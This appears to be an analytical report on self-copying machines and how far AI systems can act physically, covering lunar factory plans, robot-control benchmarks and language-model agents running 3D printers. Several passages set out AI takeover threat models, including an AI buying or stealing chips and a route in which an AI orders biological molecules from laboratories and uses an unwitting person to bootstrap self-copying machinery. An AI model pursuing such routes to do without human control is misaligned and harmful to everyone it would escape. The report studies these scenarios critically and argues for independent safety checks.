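For a one-tonne machine with 96% closure, ten doublings require 0.04 × 1 × 1,023, or about 41 tonnes of imported parts. These doublings add 1,023 tonnes of machinery, so the imports weigh about 1/25 as much as the finished machines would. But imports grow as fast as the population, so the tenth doubling alone takes about 20 of the 41 tonnes, and 20 doublings would take about 42,000 tonnes.

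Better closure only delays the problem. At 99%, the same 41 tonnes would last for twelve doublings instead of ten. If the suppliers send a fixed amount each round, growth is no longer exponential. At 96% closure, one tonne of parts is enough for 25 new machines, whether the existing population is 25 or 25,000. The formula also assumes that nothing wears out, so real machines would need more parts.

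### Printers, cubes and a factory on the Moon

The best-known attempt to build a self-copying machine is the RepRap, a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic. The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in the mid-2000s, and in 2008 the first model, called Darwin, printed a set of parts for a second printer. By the project's count, the printer could make roughly half of its own parts, measured by number rather than mass and excluding nuts, bolts and other fasteners. The printer couldn't make its motors, its electronics or the steel rods of its frame, among other parts. People bought these and assembled the machine by hand.

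The RepRap therefore did part of the constructor's job but none of the assembly. Its description was a set of computer files that anyone could copy for free, so the copying step in von Neumann's scheme was easy.

In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated robots made of identical cubes, about ten centimetres across, that could swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. A stack of four cubes picked up more cubes from fixed points where people had placed them, and assembled a second stack of four in about two and a half minutes. The robot did all the assembly but made none of the parts, and every cube already contained a motor and a microprocessor. If each cube counts as one part, the degree of self-replication is four.

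Nobody has combined the two abilities in a machine that starts from raw materials. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc planned a plant where robots would make other robots with almost no human intervention. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, still described factories in which robots construct robots as science fiction. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Fanuc's plan called for 100 supervisory staff in the first year, and a plant like this doesn't mine its own iron or make its own chips.

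The most detailed plan for a complete system came from the NASA study in the summer of 1980. It started with a 100-ton "seed" landed on the Moon. In the version Freitas and Zachary describe, mining robots dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section turns these into parts, including electronic components, and an assembly section turns the parts into machines. Meanwhile, paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor for the factory to grow onto. The team recommended that NASA begin immediately with a small laboratory demonstration, but NASA never built the factory.

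Later planners have mostly given up on making everything from the start. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) note in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure, because making chips requires heavy equipment. In their plan, the first shipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which operators on Earth control remotely. These machines build a cruder second generation out of poor lunar alloys, and later generations improve on it. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics but still imports the chips, and the sixth makes everything.

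In their spreadsheet model, the total mass landed is 12 tonnes if the machines work at half speed and 41 tonnes at full speed. The model also agrees with the formula. If the lunar industry never becomes able to make chips, the mass of imports rises exponentially, and within a few decades it becomes too expensive to launch enough chips, light as they are.

Metzger and colleagues assume that after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as easily on the Moon as people build them on Earth. Almost everything in their model after the fourth generation depends on this assumption. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of paying the operators, whose numbers have to grow with the industry until the robots can work alone. The information these operators send is also an import, but it isn't included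 in a total measured in tonnes.

More recent designs still focus on the same gap. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts from a list of materials available on the Moon and designs the machine to fit it. Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing* describes a scheme by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov in which a central "Broodmother" directs a swarm of building machines, powered by a small nuclear reactor.

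Chirikjian sees an advantage in self-copying machines that can't make all their own parts. He would make the structural parts on site and send computers, lasers and some chemicals from Earth, partly because whoever controls those imports can limit the number of machines and keep them from copying themselves unchecked for generations.

This would work well on the Moon, where everything arrives by rocket. It would be a weaker safeguard on Earth, where an AI system that couldn't make chips might buy or steal them. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and infrastructure that could maintain and multiply themselves if all humans were gone. Self-sufficient AI would need closure across a whole economy, but no single machine would have to be able to copy itself.

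### Cells and the molecular route

Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, using little more than sugar, salts and water. No human designed them and no factory supplies their parts, so not every self-copying system depends on human design.

Living cells show that self-copying is possible, but they are weaker evidence about what anyone could build. In *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Shirt-Ediss (2016) stresses that a cell works only because its membrane, chemistry and genetic information are closely coordinated. He doubts that researchers could develop these separately and join them at the end. As of Gershenson and Čejková's 2021 review of the field, nobody had demonstrated an artificial cell that could produce and maintain itself.

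But an AI system that used biology could start with existing cells. Cells are excellent constructors, and they will follow altered genetic instructions, which is how drug companies get bacteria to make human insulin. Cells also need no chips, the part that makes a self-copying factory so difficult to build.

Yudkowsky has long argued that a sufficiently capable AI could take this route. The forum post *Contra EY* quotes one version of the claim, in which the AI designs biological molecules on a computer, commercial laboratories make them to order, and a person who does not know their purpose helps put them to use. The products then build smaller and tougher machinery that copies itself. The AI would need people for the first steps, but no longer once the machinery worked.

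*Contra EY* objects that this plan leaves out trial and error, much as Lee objects to other takeover plans. Lockheed designed and built a new fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, but it could draw on decades of earlier aircraft. The post compares self-copying molecular machines to the first aeroplane, which took the Wright brothers four years, and mass production took another 23. Until the molecular machines existed, the AI would need people to carry out its experiments. The post concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without people.

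Commenters on the post disputed the 30-year figure more than the need for experiments. They replied that some of the historical delays happened because hardly anyone was working on the problem or because another technology wasn't ready. An AI could also stick to molecules whose behaviour it can predict, even if that made the design more complicated. One commenter agreed that a major new technology would take a lot of trial and error but doubted that an AI would be as slow at it as people are.

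The commenters have the stronger argument about time, because a handful of inventions chosen after the fact can't establish a minimum of 30 years for a different kind of inventor. Some of the post's technical evidence is also out of date. It mentions that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, couldn't handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that bind to them, but the 2024 version predicts both. The post's main objection still stands, because predicting a molecule's shape is much easier than designing a machine that works the first time, and no one has demonstrated that an AI could skip the experiments.

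Designing genomes with AI still takes trial and error. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that AI models trained on DNA sequences had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 of them produced working viruses. No AI had designed a functioning genome before, and a success rate of about one in twenty is remarkable for something so intricate, but nobody knew which designs would fail until people tested them in a laboratory.

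People did all the physical work. They also chose a well-studied virus as the model, decided which designs were worth making, and had the DNA made. The genomes were only around 5,000 letters long, compared with more than four million for a common gut bacterium. A bacteriophage is also only half of von Neumann's machine, because it carries a description but no constructor. It can multiply only by getting into a bacterium and using the constructor there.

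## Experiments with language models controlling robots

A language model that controls a robot also depends on machinery it did not make. Experiments measure what the model can do with a robot that people have already built, charged and set up. A few experiments vary only how the model controls the robot, which is the most direct way to find out how much the interface matters.

### Four ways to drive the same robot

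Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models from five companies on tasks that ranged from balancing a pendulum to putting a plate on a stove. Almost all the tests were in simulation. For many tasks, they gave each model several methods of control in turn.

To keep a four-legged robot standing, for example, a language model under direct control chooses a force for each of the robot's twelve joints at every step. Under programmatic control, the model writes a short Python program that chooses the forces.

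The model can also train a policy by reinforcement learning. It writes a reward function, which awards points for behaviour such as staying upright. A neural network then tries movements in simulation, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can instead steer a pretrained walking policy.

When the models controlled the simulated kitchen arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Each model made 200 attempts, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11. Newer models often got the gripper to the right object and sometimes grasped it, but then made a mistake later in the task. Every model did far better when it supervised a VLA instead of moving the arm itself.

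The results for legged robots were similar. Several models wrote programs that kept the simulated dog balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show that it was stable. No model got the humanoid, which has 29 joints, up from the ground even once. With a pretrained walking policy, the models could steer the dog through simple navigation tasks, but the best averaged only 54 points out of 100, mainly because the models lost track of the robot's position.

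A small addition to the interface could make a large difference. Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a point and how far away it was. On a set of ten arm tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% with no change to the model or the arm.

A pretrained policy is a much bigger addition than a cursor, because it is a second AI system that already has most of the skill. The VLA did worse under every language model's supervision than it did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled the VLA when leaving it alone would have worked. The supervisors were more useful on three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself. Mythos Preview solved a good share of them.

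Later researchers tried consulting the language model less often. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which a VLA called π0.5 usually controls the robot but can call GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. On the LIBERO benchmark, the source of the simulated kitchen tasks, the pair succeeded in 195 of 200 attempts, compared with 191 for the VLA alone. Astra moved the robot in only 13 of those attempts. The difference of four could easily be luck, but the language model no longer made the results worse.

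People trained these policies, so a model that uses one depends on human work. But that work is already finished, and walking policies for most commercial four-legged robots are widely available, so a model can use one without any new agreement from the people who trained it.

### Too slow to stay upright

Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The shortfall is therefore

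83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208 at best, and 83 ÷ 0.2 = 415 at worst.

A simple calculation shows why the robot can't wait. A standing robot that does nothing to correct itself falls much like a pendulum balanced upside down. If it starts from rest with a slight lean, then

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g).

Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows exponentially. For a small humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.7 metres high, τ is about 0.27 seconds. In 12 milliseconds the lean grows by a tenth of a percent, which the motors can easily correct. In 2.5 seconds it grows almost 6,000-fold, so an initial lean of a hundredth of a degree is enough to make the robot fall.

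Berman and colleagues had to pause the simulator while a model generated each command to get any results from their direct-control tests of legged robots. These scores therefore show what the models might do if they were several hundred times faster. They let the simulation run during the kitchen tasks because an arm fixed to a table doesn't fall over between commands.

A language model that is too slow to choose each of a robot's movements in real time can write a program in advance to control the robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Astra write programs that played the piano with two simulated robot hands. Each program set 45 joint positions 20 times a second, much faster than Astra could have chosen them one by one. Astra revised its program for a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" over 33 attempts in 34 minutes.

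Zhang and colleagues scored the playing from 0 to 1, deducting marks for wrong and missing notes. The finished program scored 0.90, slightly more than a controller other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. But the score for a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. The "Twinkle" program also scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had never played, but only 0.56 on a D major scale. A program written in advance can act quickly but can't change its approach when the music changes.

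### A robot dog, a beach ball and some butter

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. One team of four could use Claude, the company's language model, and the other could not. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Much of that advantage came from connecting a laptop to the dog, which was surprisingly hard. There were several ways to do it, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method too early and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. But the team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

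*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working largely alone. Both human teams had finished four of the tasks: connecting to the robot dog's camera, connecting to its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), writing a program to steer the dog, and tracking its position. Opus 4.7 did all four in 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

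The people were beginners tested on a single day, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the model would do against professionals. The faster team also had help from an older Claude model. A researcher helped Opus 4.7 by plugging the laptop into the robot dog, typing the first instruction and approving the commands. Still, Opus 4.7 took minutes to get the unfamiliar hardware working, which had been the hardest part for the people.

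Opus 4.7 never fetched the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and knock it in roughly the right direction, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People could nudge the ball back using the manufacturer's hand controller, after some practice. One of Anthropic's more experienced researchers later wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, which suggests that the model failed because of its program rather than the dog or its interface.

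In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a real wheeled robot through simple commands, such as driving a set distance, taking a photograph and going to a point on a map. The robot had to help deliver butter, which involved guessing which package contained it, finding the person who wanted it and waiting until they had taken it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials. Three people who operated the robot through the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand, averaged 95%.

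The interface can therefore account for at most a few points of the models' failures. The models planned routes straight through walls, and when the customer had left the spot marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where they had gone. Some failures were more dangerous. One model drove off the edge of some stairs while trying to get closer to photograph them as a warning. All the models are from 2025, so their scores are probably out of date, but few later studies have given people the same controls as the model.

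### One interface, very different scores

Zhang and colleagues kept the interface fixed and changed the model. They used RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks test precision, memory, long sequences of actions, unfamiliar arrangements of objects and open-ended instructions. Researchers had already published scores for 40 pretrained policies.

The language models could only set target positions, angles and openings for the two grippers. Ordinary software with no learned policy turned these into joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of its 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 policies averaged 19.3%. With the same interface, the language models GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 0.9% and 1.9% of attempts.

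Giving a weak model the same commands as a strong one barely improved its score, so the interface doesn't determine the score either.

Astra's average also combines unusually uneven results. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while every pretrained policy stayed below 1%. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best policy. In a task based on mahjong, one recording shows Astra choosing the correct tile, but it never completed the task. This gap between choosing the right action and carrying it out was clearer than it usually is in people. The best policy completed the mahjong task 90% of the time.

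The comparison was somewhat uneven because the language models received a description of each task and its scoring, while the pretrained policies did not. But nobody had trained Astra on these tasks specifically for the test.

Zhang and colleagues also interfered with the camera images and controls in eight scenes where Astra could already pick up the right object. It succeeded in all eight with every camera image upside down, in three with every target moved by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres, and in four with every axis reversed. In one of the reversed scenes, Astra wrote that it had forward and back the wrong way round, and corrected the mistake. The limits shown in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have given it a clue. Even so, a model can sometimes learn how a badly described interface works by using it.

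A success rate depends on the robot, task and rules as well as the model. Astra's success rate was 22.5% on RoboDojo, 76% in *ManipScope* (2026) and 92% in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 191 of 200 attempts on LIBERO, but its success rate in RoboDojo's published results is 7%.

### Why two teams with the same arms disagree

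Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test on real arms, described in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They gave nine models control of a pair of YAM arms made by I2RT. The six tasks, all from RoboDojo, were stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Some models ran at several settings, which made 15 configurations. Each configuration tried every task 20 times, for a total of 1,800 trials.

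A model could take up to 40 actions per trial, and each movement went through two checks before the arms made it. One limited the movement to what the arms could physically do. The other limited how far an arm could travel in a single action, to protect the equipment and anyone nearby.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, which was 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The scores include partial credit, so a score near 50% doesn't mean a model finished half the tasks. In the safe task, for example, each of three objects counted for 25%, and so did closing the lid. Full success was relatively rare. GPT-6 Astra graded every trial from the camera footage, including its own, and even a slight bias in the grading could reverse a 0.13-point lead.

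Leet and colleagues calculate that the record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. They estimated a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days by repeatedly resampling their trials. This interval accounts for chance variation in the trials, but not for the possibility that the new models in those four months were atypical. The trend also can't continue for long, because a score of 48.4% can double only once before it reaches the maximum.

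*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with the same make of arm. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight task versions. These included fitting together parts with less than a millimetre of clearance, turning dice to show a chosen number, and throwing an object into a bowl. The exception was folding both ends of a towel at once, which worked in three of five trials.

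The two teams tested different things:

| | Leet and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per trial | 40 actions | 120 minutes |
| What the model could do | Set targets for the grippers | Write and run programs, and set targets for the grippers or joints |
| What it received | Camera images and arm positions | Camera images, arm positions and measured distances |
| Who judged | GPT-6 Astra | People |
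| What counted | Partial progress | Full success only |

Jia counted only full successes, which should lower the scores, so the difference in judging can't explain why they are higher. The time allowed probably mattered a great deal. Jia's successful trials took between 11 and 51 minutes on average, depending on the task. In one 49-minute run, Astra spent 68% of the time planning and reasoning, and the arm moved for less than a quarter of it. Leet and colleagues think more actions would almost certainly have raised every model's completion rate, but they kept the limit on actions because they wanted to know whether a model was efficient enough to be useful.

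The ability to write programs also helped. In one trial, Astra had to insert a pin it was already holding. It wrote a program that found the flat end of the pin in the distance data, estimated the tip's position and calculated a corrected target for the gripper. When the arm missed the target slightly, Astra made an adjustment and continued.

There is also evidence that the models weren't the main reason the results differed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the weaker models in Leet's test, but in Jia's test each assembled two pairs of parts in all five trials. The tasks were different, though, so the results aren't directly comparable. We know that the set-up matters, but neither team varied time, programming and distance data separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

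Jia and colleagues compared two ways of using Astra. In one, called ASPIRE, a language model writes a robot program, improves it in simulation and on the real arm, and then freezes it. With Astra as the model, the program for building a block pyramid worked in 25 of 25 simulated trials but only 1 of 10 real ones. When Astra kept controlling the robot and could look again and revise its code, it built the pyramid in all 10 real trials. In Berman's tests, writing a program usually worked better than choosing every movement, but on a real table, a fixed program couldn't cope with surprises.

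Five trials are very few, though. *ManipScope* calculates for its own tests that even five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%.

Zhang and colleagues got much worse results with real robot arms. They stopped their tests after Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, only one, with the bowls, fully succeeded. They warn that these trials are a selective sample and can't establish how reliable Astra is.

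The software in Zhang's tests rejected targets that the arm couldn't reach, but didn't guarantee that a movement would avoid collisions. Leet's guard against large movements may partly explain how that team finished 1,800 trials, though the arms and tasks also differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robots need independent safety checks and a way to be stopped, because the model's own judgement isn't enough.

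### How small errors add up

Most useful jobs take many steps, and a high success rate for each step can still produce a poor result. If every one of n steps has to work, each succeeds with probability p, and the robot can't try a step again, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ.

For 20 steps, this gives:

- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Finishing 95% of the time would require a success rate of about 99.7% per step. The formula assumes that failures are independent. If one misjudged distance causes several steps to fail together, the chance of finishing can be higher than the formula gives.

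Retries make a robot much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot may try each one twice. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 95%.

A robot can retry a step only if the failure leaves everything within reach. In Leet's test, the better models usually lost points after errors they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping the safe shut too early or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot away. If 1% of steps end like that, the chance of finishing a 20-step task can't exceed 82%, however many retries the robot gets.

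Retries also use up time. If an attempt fails with probability f, a success takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing 64% of the time, so it needed nearly three tries per grasp. The best models missed 32% of the time and needed about one and a half. Opus 5 missed only a third of the time, but took an average of 6.7 actions to position the gripper, so it would have used up its 40 actions after six grasps even if it had done nothing else. These weaknesses would matter much less with a limit of two hours instead of 40 actions, which is consistent with the success of both models in Jia's assembly task.

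Slowness can itself cause failures. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to choose its next move that the motors overheated from holding the arms up, and the trial ended early.

### When the interface is the obstacle

In one of Leet's tasks, the set-up seems to have caused most of the failures. The bottles stood so far away that the arms had to stretch almost fully to reach them, and the software limited the grippers' tilt to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) either way. In 180 trials by the nine models, the arms stood one bottle upright six times and never stood two upright.

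Six successes show that the task was not quite impossible, so people had not fully determined the outcome when they placed the bottles and set the tilt limit. A more skilful controller might have pulled the bottles closer first. Leet and colleagues did not have a person try the task with the same commands, so nobody knows how much of the failure was due to the limit. There is a similar doubt about RoboDojo's simulated tasks because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, some may need continuous contact or fast motion, which a series of gripper targets can't express.

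Treating a model's low score with one interface as the limit of its abilities is a safety mistake. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do with a competent controller attached. Someone who saw only the 5.5% success rate with the kitchen arm might feel safe connecting the model to a real arm, then find that someone else had added a VLA as its controller.

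In these experiments, researchers gave the models a robot and a task, and the models worked on the task. None of the experiments measured whether a model would try to get around a guard, or find a different machine if it lost the first.

The scores also don't measure most of the human work. A model that succeeded in every trial would still have used arms that people built, calibrated and connected to power. When Astra's commands damaged Zhang's equipment, people stopped the tests, and no one asked Astra to repair the arm.

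## What a 3D printer does by itself and what people still do

For a language model, one advantage of a 3D printer over a robot arm is that software works out every movement before the print starts, so it doesn't matter if the model takes a minute to think. But the printer handles only the middle of the job. To see the rest, we can follow a plastic bracket for a kitchen shelf from the request until someone screws it to the wall.

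### From a request to a shape

Somebody first has to measure the shelf and decide how much weight the bracket should hold. A designer then draws the bracket in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which stores exact surfaces and dimensions. A language model can also draw it by writing a short program that builds the shape from instructions such as "make a plate 60 millimetres long" and "cut two holes in it".

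A part designed by an AI model can look right on a screen and still be useless. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight models on writing programs for 300 parts each. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 (18% of the total) also met the engineering requirements, such as the right dimensions, the right number of holes and walls at least a millimetre thick.

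Singh and colleagues then simulated loads on some of the parts and compared the stress and bending with those in a reference design. When the simulation could run on both the model's part and the reference, the two matched in 27 to 46% of cases, depending on the model. A part that bends much less than the reference also fails this test, so some of the parts that failed might have worked well as brackets. In a separate test, the models had to specify how two given parts join. Their joints moved correctly only 7.5 to 15.8% of the time.

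Each model had one attempt per task, and all eight are older than the best models of autumn 2026. They also did much better at changing existing parts, succeeding in 59 to 72% of edits. This matters because anyone who needs a bracket can start from one of the many free designs online.

Some benchmarks, such as *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), leave out objects made of several parts. Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, concentrated on them, with 106 designs that included chairs, tables and card holders. Their results show how quickly models have improved:

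| Model | Program ran | Valid geometry | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 66% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 90% | 58% |

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a little over two years before Astra. Each model received a list of the components, how they connect and how much clearance to leave between them. Even so, Astra's clearances were off by a third of a millimetre on average. People who print parts that slide together usually leave only a few tenths of a millimetre, so an error of that size can make a joint jam or rattle. Dong and colleagues had an AI model judge from the drawings whether a design would work, and nobody tested the chairs by sitting on them.

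Physical tests are rarer. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) describes RocketSmith, a system in which AI agents designed high-powered rockets and prepared the files for printing. Its developers flew four rockets. At best, the altitude reached was within 16% of the calculated one, and two of the rockets came back fit to fly again. The flights show that parts designed this way can survive real forces at least sometimes. But a person could guide RocketSmith through the design, so the flights can't tell us what the agents would have managed alone.

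### From a shape to a list of movements

The CAD program next converts the bracket into a mesh, a skin of flat triangles. The most common mesh format, STL, records neither the material nor the units, so a bracket drawn in inches can come out 25 times too small.

A slicer is a program that cuts a 3D shape into layers, typically 0.2 millimetres thick, and plans the nozzle's path through each one. A person usually chooses the plastic, how solid the inside should be and the object's orientation on the printer. Printed plastic is weaker between layers than within them, so a bracket printed in the wrong orientation can snap under a load it would otherwise hold. The slicer's developers chose defaults for hundreds of other settings, which beginners mostly leave unchanged.

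Beginners increasingly ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT for settings. According to *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026), experts look for defects in a finished print and adjust the settings responsible. The paper proposes a system that treats the language model as an imperfect expert. The model gives advice in ordinary language rather than choosing all the settings itself, and software converts that advice into guidance for a program that searches for the best combination.

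The shape may also need to change. Each layer has to rest on the one below, and George and colleagues note that surfaces leaning more than about 45 degrees from vertical are hard to print without temporary supports. A slicer can flag these overhangs and add supports, but it can't redesign the bracket, so an engineer goes back and forth between the CAD program and the slicer until the part is printable.

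AgentsCAD attempts to automate that work. Fixed rules find the overhangs, one language model proposes changes such as turning the part over or sloping an edge, and another examines pictures of the result. George and colleagues demonstrated it on a birdhouse and claim only that it partly solves the problem.

The slicer writes its plan in G-code, the line-by-line command language that most 3D printers and many machine tools follow. A typical line looks like this:

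`G1 X50 Y20 E2.1 F1800`

The command G1 X50 Y20 E2.1 F1800 moves the print head in a straight line (G1) to the point 50 millimetres across and 20 millimetres back (X50 Y20), at 1,800 millimetres a minute (F1800), or 30 millimetres a second. As the head moves, the printer feeds the filament, the plastic wire that it melts, to its 2.1-millimetre mark (E2.1).

If the nozzle starts at X0 Y0 and the filament position is zero, the nozzle travels √(50² + 20²) ≈ 54 millimetres in 1.8 seconds. Filament is usually 1.75 millimetres thick, so 2.1 millimetres of it contain about 5 cubic millimetres of plastic. Over 54 millimetres, in a layer 0.2 millimetres high, that plastic forms a line just under half a millimetre wide.

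Even a small bracket takes thousands of these commands. A language model could write them, but there would be no benefit, because free slicers produce them in seconds.

The printer's firmware, the built-in software that runs the machine, turns each command into pulses for the motors. Common firmware also rejects moves beyond the edge of the printing area, won't push filament through a cold nozzle, and switches off the heater if the temperature readings stop making sense. These guards protect the printer and the room, but they don't prevent it from printing a bracket that can't hold a jar.

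The printer's designers had already set other limits on what it can make. The Creality Ender 5 Plus, a consumer model, can print objects up to 35 by 35 by 40 centimetres. Its nozzle reaches about 260 °C, hot enough for common plastics but not for PEEK, a much tougher plastic that needs closer to 400 °C. Its maker claims an accuracy of about a tenth of a millimetre.

### While the printer is running

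Once the print starts, most printers work through the list of instructions without checking the bracket. A sensor measures the temperature of the nozzle, but if the bracket comes loose at the fortieth layer, the nozzle keeps squeezing plastic into the air for hours. Some newer printers have cameras that detect the resulting tangle, which users call spaghetti.

Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani (2024), in *LLM-3D Print*, quote failure rates from earlier research. About 20% of prints in PLA, a very common plastic, failed. With ABS, which is tougher, 34% of the material went to waste. Overall failure rates reached 41.1%, and human error caused 26.3% of those failures. If prints fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is

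0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Those figures were published between 2013 and 2019, and printers have improved since. Figures from the manufacturer Prusa are more revealing because they separate failed prints from those that only needed the user's attention. With its MMU2S, an attachment that switches between filaments, about 7% of prints failed and another 19% needed attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers use agentic AI to monitor and correct 3D prints*.

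With someone in the room, ten prints in a row would all succeed about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). With no one there, that would drop to about 5% (0.74¹⁰) if every print that needed attention would have failed without it.

### A language model in place of the attendant

Jadhav and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to give the attendant's job to GPT-4o. They fitted an Ender 5 Plus printer with two cameras, one above the print and one in front. After every layer, the printer paused and moved its nozzle out of the way, and the cameras photographed the part. GPT-4o received these pictures, the pictures of the previous layer, and a description of the object.

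The team divided the work among several agents. One examined the pictures and listed defects. A planning agent worked out what information would explain them, such as the current speed or temperature, and an executor requested it from the printer. Another planner then wrote a fix, which an executor turned into commands. A supervisor tracked these steps and had the print resumed.

The agents could change the print speed, the flow of plastic, the fan, the nozzle and bed temperatures, the nozzle height, and how far the printer pulled back the filament between lines. They had no access to the slicer or the part's G-code, so they could not change the part's shape.

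In early tests, the team gave the model the printer's full documentation, and the model occasionally shut the printer down, typically because it mistook a persistent error for a critical failure. The team then gave it a shorter list of commands that left out shutdowns, restarts and permanent firmware changes. By the team's account, the list was an instruction to the model, and no software blocked the commands it left out.

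The test objects included a wrench, raised letters and a single-layer square 100 millimetres across. For the wrench and the letters, the team printed the first layer with default settings, then cut the flow of plastic by 25% and set the speed to 170 millimetres a second. Before the ninth layer of the wrench, they also disturbed the nozzle's vertical movement by hand, so that the model couldn't find the cause in a record of commands.

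GPT-4o had detected by the tenth layer that the height was wrong, and it kept trying to correct it. The finished wrench had cleaner edges and fewer gaps than a wrench printed without the model's help, which got worse as printing went on. But the model never got rid of the fine strings of plastic on its wrench, partly because the nozzle oozed whenever the printer paused for pictures.

Jadhav and colleagues compared GPT-4o's diagnoses with those of experts and of 14 engineers, whose experience ranged from basic to advanced. GPT-4o found the major defects about as well as people did, and in two layers it flagged separation before the experts did. But it also confused blobs with strings and reported warping in several layers where the experts listed none.

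The published version of the study adds compression tests. Fabbaloo's *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026) reports how the peak load of parts printed with the model's help compared with the baseline:

- square structure: 5 times
- auxetic structure, which gets wider when stretched: 2.5 times
- hexagonal cell: 1.6 times
- hemisphere: 1.3 times

Wevolver's *AI saves 3D prints in real time* (2026), a repost of the university's own article, gives only the largest gain, 5.06 times.

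The fivefold gain is impressive, but it started from a low baseline. The team used an unusually wide nozzle that the printer had no preset for, and the first prints of the wrench and letters used a quarter less plastic than the default. If the baseline parts in the compression tests had similar disadvantages, the result shows that a language model can correct a badly adjusted printer, and a well-adjusted one would have much less room to improve.

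No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. Later work mostly cites it or applies its idea in other settings, as *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026) does for printers that fuse powder with a laser. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so a current model could probably do more with the same cameras than the model in the study did.

The model was also slow, taking 15 to 45 seconds per layer. A bracket 40 millimetres tall has 200 layers at the usual thickness, so the checks would add between 50 minutes and two and a half hours. Jadhav and colleagues suggest checking only every few layers.

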